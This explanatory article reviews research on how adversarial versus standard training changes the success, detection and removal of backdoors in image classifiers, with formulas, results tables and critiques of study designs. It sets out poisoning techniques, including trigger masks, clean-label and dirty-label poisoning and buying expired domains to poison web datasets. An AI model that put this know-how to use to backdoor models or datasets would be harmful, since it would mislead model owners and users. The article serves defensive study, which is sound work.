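# How adversarial and standard training affect backdoor detection and removal in image classifiers

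## Standard training, adversarial training and implanted backdoors

An image classifier is a program that learns from many labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An attacker who tampers with those examples can leave a backdoor in the classifier, a hidden rule that assigns any image with a certain pattern to a class the attacker chose. The classifier still works normally on images without the pattern, so its owner has little reason to suspect a backdoor.

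Standard training uses images as they are, while adversarial training uses slightly altered versions that an algorithm chooses to mislead the classifier as much as possible. Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against small malicious changes to the images a finished classifier receives, rather than backdoors. But it also changes what the classifier learns from its training images, including poisoned ones. This could make backdoors easier or harder to implant, find and remove, which matters to anyone who trains on collected data or receives a finished model from someone else.

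Large image collections often consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that whoever buys an expired web domain decides what later users will download from it. They calculated that 60 US dollars would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images each. With 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. They knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

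People who receive a finished model may never see the data it was trained on. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one percentage point. Adversarial training is slow, which makes it more tempting to outsource. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) found that it took 25 times as long as standard training.

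### The two training objectives

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, written θ, so as to make a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier's answer for an image x gets further from the correct label y. Standard training minimises the average loss over the n training images:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

A classifier trained this way can be very accurate and very easy to fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell to 6.4% once they nudged every pixel in the direction that raised the loss. Adversarial training puts such nudges into the objective:

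$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and the condition under "max" means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8, usually written 8/255. For each image, the inner part searches for the change within the budget that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to make that loss small. The label stays the same. Other limits are possible. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) also trained classifiers against changes that move pixels without changing their values.

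For a neural network there is no practical way to find the exact worst change, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats one small step several times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Suppose one pixel value is 100 in the original image, the budget is 8 and the step size α is 2. The value must then stay between 92 and 108. PGD starts from a random point in that range, say 107. The gradient (∇) is the rate at which the loss changes as the pixel value rises; suppose it is slightly positive. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so it raises the value by the full step of 2, to 109. That is outside the permitted range, so the projection (Π) moves it back to the nearest permitted value, 108. PGD updates all the other pixel values in the image in the same way at the same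 time.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven steps can change a pixel value by up to 14 units, enough to reach either edge of the allowed range from most starting points. Training then updates the classifier's parameters using the altered image and its correct label, and the search starts from a new random point each time the image is used again. Each update therefore needs eight forward and backward passes instead of the one in standard training, which accounts for most of the extra computation.

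An approximate search could miss the worst change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches will not find a much worse change, though an isolated one could still exist where no gradient leads.

### Implanting a backdoor

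Backdoors differ from the adversarial examples that PGD produces, though the two are easy to confuse. An adversarial example is fitted to one image, and making it doesn't alter the training process. A backdoor is implanted during training, and afterwards a single pattern, called the trigger, causes the classifier to assign practically any image to a particular class, called the target class.

To implant one, the attacker puts the trigger on a small share of the training images (the poisoning rate) and sees to it that they carry the label of the target class. Training does the rest, because the trigger turns out to predict the label. For a trigger that is a local patch, such as a small checkerboard in a corner, the poisoned image is

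$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,t$$

where t is the trigger pattern and m is a mask with a 1 at every pixel that the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication goes pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces what lay beneath it and the rest of the picture stays intact. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

A whole-image trigger changes every pixel a little. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a second picture, for example a Hello Kitty cartoon, into photographs of faces:

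$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t$$

In this formula, α is the strength of the blend, not the step size in PGD. An attacker can keep α low in the training images, where someone might notice the trigger, and raise it when using the backdoor. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists geometric warps of the image and natural attributes, such as a pair of glasses, as triggers.

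Most of these triggers fall outside the budget of adversarial training. A black-and-white patch can change a pixel value by up to 255, about thirty times a budget of 8, though only at a few pixels. A blend with α = 0.1 can change a value by about 25, and every change fits within the budget only when α is below roughly 0.03. A classifier that gives stable answers to all changes within the budget may therefore still react strongly to a trigger. The training objective does not determine whether it will, so this has to be tested by experiment.

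The attacker must also decide how to label the poisoned images. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. The model quickly learns to associate the trigger with that class, but a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 such images among 50,000 and ranked the whole set using a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. They found about 20 of the 100 by looking through the 300 images ranked most suspicious.

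Clean-label poisoning avoids the mismatch by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. On its own, this works poorly under standard training. Even with the trigger on 25% of the target class, Turner and colleagues exceeded a 50% success rate for only one class. Their explanation is that the classifier can learn to label a bird correctly from the bird itself, without relying much on the trigger. They made the attack effective by first distorting the poisoned images, for instance with PGD against a separate model, so that the trigger became the easier feature to learn. The attacker runs PGD once, before training, so it does not make the victim's training adversarial.

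The two label types can be hard to separate in practice, as the expired-domain attack shows. Someone who buys an expired domain cannot edit the captions attached to its pictures, but can choose domains whose captions already name the target class and replace the pictures with any others. This produces mislabelled examples without changing a label.

### What the attacker controls

Some attackers can only add images to the training set. Chen and colleagues assumed such an attacker, who knew neither the victim's model nor the rest of its training data. In a face recognition set of around 600,000 images, 57 poisoned photographs with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger gave an attack success rate above 90%, and 115 with a blended pattern gave one above 80%. The victim still chooses the training method in this setting, and can use it as a defence or unintentionally make the problem worse.

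In Gu and colleagues' work, the attacker trains the model and may add poisoned images, change the training algorithm's settings or write the parameters by hand. The model only has to have the structure the customer ordered and reach the accuracy the customer expects on held-out images. Retraining by the customer may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US street sign classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. The customer can order an adversarially trained model, but the attacker would do that training.

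An attacker who trains the model can adjust the poisoning until it survives adversarial training, while one who only contributes images has to guess how the victim will use them. Results for one kind of attacker therefore do not necessarily apply to the other.

### Three measures

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and that the target class is "bird".

| Measure | Images tested | Outcome | Result |
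|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1,000 unmodified images | 900 classified correctly | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | The same 1,000 after PGD | 450 classified correctly | 45% |
| Attack success rate | 900 images of other classes, with the trigger added | 810 classified as "bird" | 90% |

The attack success rate excludes the 100 real birds, following Turner and colleagues' definition. If it included them, a classifier with no backdoor that labelled all the birds, and nothing else, as birds would score 10%. The rate should also be read alongside clean accuracy, because a broken classifier that labels every image "bird" has an attack success rate of 100% but a clean accuracy of 10%.

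Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack used to measure it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of images correctly after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty, all with the same perturbation budget of 8. Robust accuracy also does not directly measure a network's response to a backdoor, because the perturbed test images do not contain the trigger.

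### Where a defender can act

A defender can filter the training data before training, inspect the trained model for a backdoor, or repair a model that looks suspect. The guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes methods for all three, including searching for outliers among the training images, reconstructing the trigger from the model, and retraining the model. According to NIST, filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data.

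Which of these options are available depends on the attacker. A developer with a poisoned collection can try all of them, but a customer of a dishonest trainer cannot usefully filter the training data. In the scenario of Soremekun and colleagues, the customer supplies training images known to be clean and the trainer then adds the poison, which leaves only inspection and repair. Both usually require some trustworthy images. Every scenario in the review *SoK* (2025) gives the defender a clean set that was not used in training, so a defender without one is worse off than the published results suggest.

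The training method may affect filtering, even though filtering comes before the final model is trained. Several filters first train a network on the suspect data, then look for images whose internal activations stand out. If adversarial training changes how that network learns, the filter will have different activations to examine.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison between standard and adversarial training is fair when only the training method changes. The images, poisoned subset, trigger, labels, network architecture and test must stay the same, because a change in any of them could also affect the results.

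The influential paper *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) claims that adversarial training strengthens backdoors. It bases this claim on a fair comparison between pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same clean-label poisoning. Its tests of filters and repair methods, however, compare standard training with dirty-label poisoning to adversarial training with clean-label poisoning. There may have been a practical reason for this, because a plain clean-label patch often fails under standard training and leaves little to detect. But clean-label images are harder to spot regardless of the training, so these tests cannot show how much of the difference is due to the training.

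Smaller mismatches are also common. Gao and colleagues used clean labels and a poisoning rate of 0.5% in their first patch experiments on CIFAR-10, then dirty labels and a rate of 1% in a later set. Poisoning rates are not always percentages of the same total either. Weng and colleagues report a rate of 5% on ImageNet, with every poisoned image from the target class. Each of ImageNet's thousand classes contains only about 0.1% of the images, so the 5% must be a share of the target class.

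Even in an otherwise fair comparison, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a classifier might resist a trigger simply because it has learned less of everything. To control for this, Gao and colleagues also trained classifiers on randomly perturbed images and compared the adversarially trained one with whichever of these classifiers had about the same clean accuracy.

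## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

A classifier trained to withstand small changes to images usually makes more mistakes on unaltered ones. Weng and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained on the same poisoned data. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 90% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.4% to 55.5% on ImageNet, while robust accuracy rose from zero to 48.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1% to 18.4% on ImageNet. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

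The loss in clean accuracy depends on the settings. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues varied the budget, the number of PGD steps and the network's width (the number of filters in each layer).

| Training | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.0% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 8, 5 steps | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| Adversarial, budget 8, 10 steps | 76.5% | 53.2% |
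| Adversarial, budget 16, 10 steps | 62.8% | 50.3% |
| Standard, double width | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial, double width, budget 8, 5 steps | 83.7% | 57.0% |

Doubling the perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy by another 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.9 on ImageNet. Doubling the network's width narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training by about three points on both datasets. On ImageNet, nearly half of that narrowing came from the wider standard network being less accurate than the original one.

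Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy less when the perturbation budget is smaller. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained WideResNet-28-10, a larger CIFAR-10 network, with a one-step search that takes little compute. Clean accuracy was 89.0% with a budget of 2, 85.7% with 4 and 79.8% with 8. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 96% for the same architecture after standard training, so the three budgets lowered accuracy by roughly 7, 10 and 16 points.

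### How far the gap has narrowed

Weng and colleagues' figures date from 2020, and adversarially trained classifiers have improved a great deal since. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The paper measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, from 2024, scored slightly higher under attack (75.28%) but lower on clean images (93.6%). The best standard classifier in the survey has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

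ImageNet remains harder. Bunzel's most robust ImageNet model has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, while the best standard model has 91.0% clean accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a model of the same type with 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. Both results use a perturbation budget of 4, half of what Weng and colleagues used, so part of the improvement on their 55.5% comes from an easier task.

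Bunzel collected 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The best standard model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same years, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to 14. But this compares average robust models with the single best standard one. When Bunzel matched each model to a standard network of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 (at a budget of 8) and 8.5 on ImageNet. This comparison isn't fully fair either, because the standard accuracies come from other publications with their own training recipes, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra data.

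Extra data seems to have helped most on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images from a generative model. Its clean accuracy was 77.2% with only real images and 94.4% with nine generated images for every real one. Robust accuracy under PGD also rose by 17 points. The network and the budget stayed the same, so the improvement came from the data. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other architectures may gain less.

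Size and architecture made less difference. When Wu and colleagues replaced their transformer with a larger one and trained it for just as long, clean accuracy rose from 94.35% to 94.75%. The smaller one was already a point ahead of the previous best model, a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. On ImageNet, *EasyRobust* (2025) found that a small transformer beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 4.3 in robust accuracy. Reznik and colleagues' four ImageNet models range in clean accuracy from 71.0% for a ResNet-101 to 79.7% for a transformer more than four times its size. But the ResNet also had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation, so size and architecture don't explain the whole gap.

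### Why the gap arises

The usual explanation is that some features of an image predict its class well but become unreliable when the image changes slightly. Suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by fur texture or ear shape. Fur texture makes certain pixels 3 units brighter than average in cats and 3 units darker in dogs, and it gives the right answer for 95% of photographs. Ear shape produces a contrast of 60 units but gives the right answer for only 85%. With standard training, the classifier will rely heavily on texture.

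Under adversarial training with a budget of 8, PGD can darken some pixels in a photograph of a cat by 6 units and give the cat the texture of a dog. The label remains "cat", so the texture now indicates the wrong class, and the classifier learns to rely on the ears instead. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs then falls towards 85%. With a budget of 2, the cat's texture would become fainter but still indicate the right class, which is why a larger budget tends to reduce clean accuracy more. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy so little on MNIST for a similar reason, since the pen strokes are nearly white on black and hard to erase with small changes.

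Weng and colleagues looked for this effect with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the prediction. The adversarially trained network's maps followed the visible object more closely than the standard network's. However, they printed maps for only two images, and a network can use large, visible features without using them as people do.

Reznik and colleagues generated images on which two adversarially trained ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people which answer was right. Each model's answer matched the person's about half the time, as expected by chance, whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. They cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which found that people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model when it disagreed with a standard one. Adversarial training may therefore discard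 many brittle features without leaving the ones a person would choose.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that found an inherent conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, and work by Pang and colleagues that argued for reconciling the two by defining robustness differently. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. But the paper compares this method with other forms of adversarial training, so its results show that those methods lost some accuracy unnecessarily, but don't show that adversarial training can match the clean accuracy of standard training.

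In the cat and dog example, the loss is unavoidable because the brittle feature is the better predictor. Real networks are rarely at that limit. If 50 million extra images can add 17 points at the same budget, much of that network's gap came from a shortage of data rather than a conflict between the two goals.

Some of the remaining loss may come from the labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best model. Based on answers from three team members and GPT-4, they judged that 727 of the images no longer fit their labels. Some of these clearly showed another class. The researchers also have preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training produce such images, in which case adversarial training would partly teach the classifier wrong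 answers.

### The cost in computation

The 25-fold increase in training time that Soremekun and colleagues reported is a rough average. Adversarial training with 20 PGD steps took nearly 25 hours, while standard training took just under one hour. For networks without a backdoor, adversarial training took 14 times as long as standard training on CIFAR-10 and 82 times as long on MNIST, with the same number of PGD steps. Bartoldson and colleagues counted operations instead of hours and found that a ten-step search makes each training step require nine times as many operations.

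The methods that narrowed the accuracy gap require even more computation. Wu and colleagues trained their best model for 10,000 rounds of 50,000 images each, or 500 million images in all. At the speed they report, that takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, even though the dataset consists of tiny pictures in only ten classes. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

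A one-step search takes much less computation, but it can fail in a way that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the simplest one-step method at a budget of 8 produced networks with 84.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Three more careful one-step methods had lower clean accuracy, between 75% and 80%, but withstood AutoAttack on 36% to 42% of images. Weng and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a one-step search and kept 84.9% clean accuracy, but they tested it only against a one-step attack, which can't rule out the same failure.

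### Why clean accuracy is a poor warning sign

Clean accuracy reveals little about backdoors either. Soremekun and colleagues used both standard and adversarial training on networks with and without poisoned images, and all the poisoned images had dirty labels. Their adversarial training limited the overall change to an image, not the change to each pixel, and kept that limit fairly small. This is probably why it lowered clean accuracy by only about four points on CIFAR-10.

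| CIFAR-10 training images | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.42% | 90.28% |
| 1% poisoned, one patch | 94.18% | 89.80% |
| 1% poisoned, two patches | 94.47% | 90.22% |
| 30% poisoned, fixed faint pattern | 91.72% | 81.82% |
| 30% poisoned, faint pattern made by an adversarial attack | 82.79% | 80.38% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, no backdoored network's clean accuracy was more than half a point below that of its clean counterpart, and one was slightly above it. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy around 90%, chance alone moves a score by about 0.3 points. Robust accuracy was no better for identifying backdoored networks. It was 68.6% for the clean adversarially trained network and 68.3% and 68.2% for the two with patch backdoors. The patches still worked on most triggered images under both standard and adversarial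 training.

Poisoning 30% of the images lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 12 points. This is unsurprising, since the attacker gives wrong labels to nearly a third of the training set. Across all three datasets and four triggers, the average loss was 2.4 points under both adversarial and standard training. Adversarial training therefore made backdoors neither easier nor harder to notice from clean accuracy.

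Adversarial training may make it harder to notice a loss of clean accuracy caused by a backdoor, because the owner of a suspect model has no clean counterpart to compare it with and can only judge whether its accuracy is plausible. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, published figures for the same architecture are a fair guide. For an adversarially trained one, anything from 75% to 96% is plausible at a perturbation budget of 8/255, depending on the data, the network and the search for adversarial examples. That range is wide enough that a dishonest trainer could blame even a ten-point loss on the training method.

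### Judging a defence by what it gives up

Defences against backdoors can also lower clean accuracy, and a low attack success rate means little if the classifier no longer recognises the target class. When Weng and colleagues filtered poisoned ImageNet data before adversarial training, the attack success rate fell from 65.4% to 11.9%. This was largely because the network seldom predicted the target class at all. Fewer than half of the images the filter removed were poisoned, and the rest were good examples of the target class. The network then recognised only 8% of the real images of that class, compared with 38% without the filter.

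Such damage would barely change overall clean accuracy, because the target class is one of a thousand and a 30-point loss in that class lowers the average by 0.03 points. Anyone evaluating a defence on a dataset with many classes needs the accuracy on the target class as well as the average.

When the loss of clean accuracy is spread over all classes, the defence may do more harm than good. For example, a defence that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 80% prevents 80 errors in every 100 triggered images but causes 10 more in every 100 ordinary ones. It reduces total errors only if more than about one image in nine carries the trigger, which is unlikely in ordinary use. An owner might still accept the extra errors if the attacker's chosen error, such as a missed stop sign, is far worse than an ordinary one.

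## How readily a backdoor takes hold under each kind of training

Clean-label poisoning often fails under standard training, but Weng and colleagues found that it works much better under adversarial training. Their main experiment used a 5% poisoning rate, and the trigger was a sticker in the bottom-right corner, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. The attack success rate rose from 17.2% under standard training to 67.2% under adversarial training on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

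Weng and colleagues deliberately used a weak attack. They left out the distortion that Turner and colleagues had used to strengthen clean-label poisoning, so that it wouldn't interfere with adversarial training. A more careful attacker could do better against the standard networks, so the 3.9% on ImageNet doesn't show that standard training is safe.

The number of images the attack needed is also unclear. On ImageNet, where the poisoning rate must be a share of the target class, 5% is about 65 images. On CIFAR-10, 5% could mean 250 images (5% of the class) or 2,500 (5% of the whole training set). The larger number fits better with the results of Turner and colleagues, who put a trigger on 1,250 images and rarely got a success rate above 50% under standard training. If the poisoning rates are shares of the whole set, Weng and colleagues' 2.5% is also 1,250 images, and their success rate was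 30.8%.

### Other triggers and other kinds of robust training

Weng and colleagues then varied the trigger's type, size and position, and the poisoning rate. Each cell below gives the attack success rate under standard training, then under adversarial training.

| Change to the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% → 67.2% | 64.1% → 99.9% | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| Watermark instead of sticker | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
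| Blue removed instead of sticker | not possible | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |
| Smallest sticker (1 × 1, or 7 × 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Poisoning rate of 1% | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Sticker in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |

Including the intermediate sizes and rates, there were 23 pairs of networks, and the adversarially trained network was more vulnerable in every pair. The smallest increase was 6.7 points, for the watermark on CIFAR-10, which already worked well under standard training. The largest was 73.7 points, for the sticker on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%. Moving the sticker to a random corner halved its success rate on the standard CIFAR-10 network but lowered it by less than five points on the adversarially trained one.

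The form of adversarial training mattered more. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues used the same ImageNet sticker but changed how adversarial training searched for perturbations.

| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.4% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial, one-step search | 65.2% | 18.8% |
| Adversarial, limit on the overall change | 61.3% | 54.1% |
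| Adversarial, budget 8, 5 steps | 55.5% | 65.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 8, 10 steps | 53.2% | 72.1% |
| Adversarial, budget 16, 10 steps | 50.3% | 70.2% |

The attack success rate rises almost steadily as clean accuracy falls. On MNIST, reducing the perturbation budget from 0.3 to 0.15 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) lowered the attack success rate from 67.2% to 37.7%. However, Gao and colleagues found that more robust training can instead hinder the attacker when the budget is larger or the perturbations move pixels.

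The table suggests that a network may rely on the sticker simply because it has become worse at recognising the target class. Weng and colleagues did not test this directly, for example by training a standard network on fewer images until its clean accuracy also fell to 55%. Their closest experiment was to double the width of the networks. This raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by more than four points, yet the attack still succeeded on 99.8% of images. On ImageNet, the two wider networks had attack success rates of 16.8% and 68.5%.

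The effect also occurs without PGD. Weng and colleagues tried interval bound propagation, which calculates how far a network's outputs could move if every pixel value varied within the budget, and trains the network against the worst case. This guarantees robustness for some images instead of relying on a search for adversarial examples. The attack success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST and, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, from 81.8% to 100% on CIFAR-10. But clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also dropped from 88.7% to 50.8%, so this test has the same weakness.

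How far the attack success rate can rise depends heavily on the network's architecture. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the standard CIFAR-10 network in the certified-training test already had a success rate of 99.9%, compared with 64.1% in the main experiment. Adding denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal activations, raised the rate from 64.1% to 99.6% under standard training, without improving robustness or reducing accuracy. A standard network can therefore be as easy to backdoor as an adversarially trained one. On MNIST, the same layers held the rate down to 20.8% under adversarial training.

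### Why a trigger might become more useful

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features that each kind of training rewards. A standard network can recognise a bird from many faint cues, so the sticker adds little. Adversarial training makes faint cues, such as the fur texture in the cat and dog example, unreliable. But with a budget of 8, PGD can only reduce the contrast between a black and a white pixel from 255 units to 239. The sticker stays almost unchanged and still predicts the label, so the network learns to use it.

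Adversarial training also distorts every image, much as Turner and colleagues distorted the poisoned ones, and it generates new distortions throughout training. This may be why the weak attack no longer needed the poisoned images to be distorted beforehand.

The blue-channel trigger, which sets the blue value of every pixel in a small region to zero and leaves red and green unchanged, also worked better after adversarial training. Weng and colleagues describe this trigger as non-robust from a human point of view. The result is therefore a problem for their suggestion that adversarially trained networks favour backdoor triggers because they rely on high-level features that match human perception.

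It is less of a problem for the idea that the trigger only has to survive perturbation. If a pixel's blue value is 120, the trigger lowers it to 0, and PGD with a budget of 8 can raise it back only to 8. The trigger is therefore a robust feature under the training objective, even if it is hard for a person to notice. In yellow or very dark parts of a picture, blue is already close to zero, so the trigger changes almost nothing, which could explain why it succeeded less often than the sticker.

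### The opposite average with dirty labels

Soremekun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that backdoors are about 12% more effective (in relative terms) in standard models than in adversarially trained ones, whatever the type of attack. They trained backdoored networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with four triggers on each. The attack success rate averaged 75.86% under standard training and 67.83% under adversarial training.

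Their individual results are less uniform. Each cell again gives standard training first.

| Trigger, with dirty labels | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, 1% poisoned | 100.0% → 100.0% | 97.5% → 96.3% | 99.1% → 82.6% |
| Two patches, 1% poisoned | 100.0% → 100.0% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 100.0% → 99.9% |
| Fixed faint pattern, 30% poisoned | 38.6% → 37.5% | 43.5% → 33.3% | 99.0% → 21.1% |
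| Faint pattern made by an adversarial attack, 30% poisoned | 25.3% → 59.9% | 54.6% → 61.0% | 53.0% → 22.7% |
| Average | 66.0% → 74.3% | 73.8% → 72.6% | 87.8% → 56.6% |

Most of the overall gap comes from one pair of networks, those with the fixed faint pattern on CIFAR-10. Without that pair, the averages are 73.8% and 72.1%. On MNIST, adversarial training made the backdoors more effective on average. It also made the pattern generated by an adversarial attack more effective on two of the three datasets.

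All six patch backdoors succeeded on at least 97.5% of images under standard training, which left almost no room for an increase like the one Weng and colleagues found. The patches succeeded so often because the poisoned images were mislabelled. When a picture of a truck is labelled "bird", only the patch supports the label, so the network has to use the patch to predict "bird". With clean labels, the picture does show a bird, and the network needs the patch only if the training makes the bird hard to recognise.

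Attack success was also near its maximum in Weng and colleagues' own networks. With dirty labels and standard training, their sticker succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 98.1% of ImageNet images. The clean-label sticker reached only 65.4% on ImageNet, even with the help of adversarial training. Standard training therefore protects mainly against attackers who cannot get wrong labels into the data, and does little against those who can, such as buyers of expired domains.

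The faint patterns also differ from the patches in that PGD can remove much of them. Soremekun and colleagues limited the square root of the sum of PGD's squared changes to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this lets PGD change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 units out of 255, or a single value by about 128. The fixed pattern was so faint that they had to amplify it 25 times to make it visible in print. Training against such perturbations should make a network less likely to depend on a pattern of similar strength, which fits the fall from 99.0% to 21.1% on CIFAR-10. The 21.1% overstates the backdoor's effect, because Soremekun and colleagues also counted triggered images that already belonged to the target class.

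This doesn't explain why the pattern made by an adversarial attack became more effective on MNIST, or why one visible patch lost 16.5 points on CIFAR-10. Some of these differences may be due to chance. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained several attacks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. The success rates of a patch and of a blended picture varied by less than half a point, but the success rate of WaNet, which slightly warps the image, ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Soremekun and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both give a single figure for each setting, so a 30-point difference between two networks with a subtle trigger may be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain 23 increases out of 23.

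### What theory can prove

A classifier can learn a backdoor only if it has spare capacity for a rule that doesn't affect its answers on ordinary images. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure this as memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a type of classifier could label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary data. They prove that, for classification into two classes, an attacker can implant a backdoor if and only if this capacity is at least one for the available triggers.

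Suppose that a corner pixel is black in every ordinary image of a handwritten digit. A classifier that adds up weighted pixel values can give that pixel any weight without changing how it classifies ordinary digits, because the pixel's value is always zero. An attacker can use that weight for a backdoor. More generally, Manoj and Blum show that if such a classifier takes d input values but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, its memorization capacity is at least d − s.

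For adversarial training, they analyse a loss that counts an image as an error if any permitted trigger can make the classifier get it wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{p\in F}\;\mathbf{1}\{h(p(x))\neq y\}$$

Here h is the classifier, S is the training set, p is one way of adding a trigger and F is the set of permitted ways. The last term is 1 if the classifier gets the altered image wrong and 0 otherwise. Manoj and Blum prove that a defender who has enough data and can minimise this loss will either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or see a high loss that exposes the poisoning.

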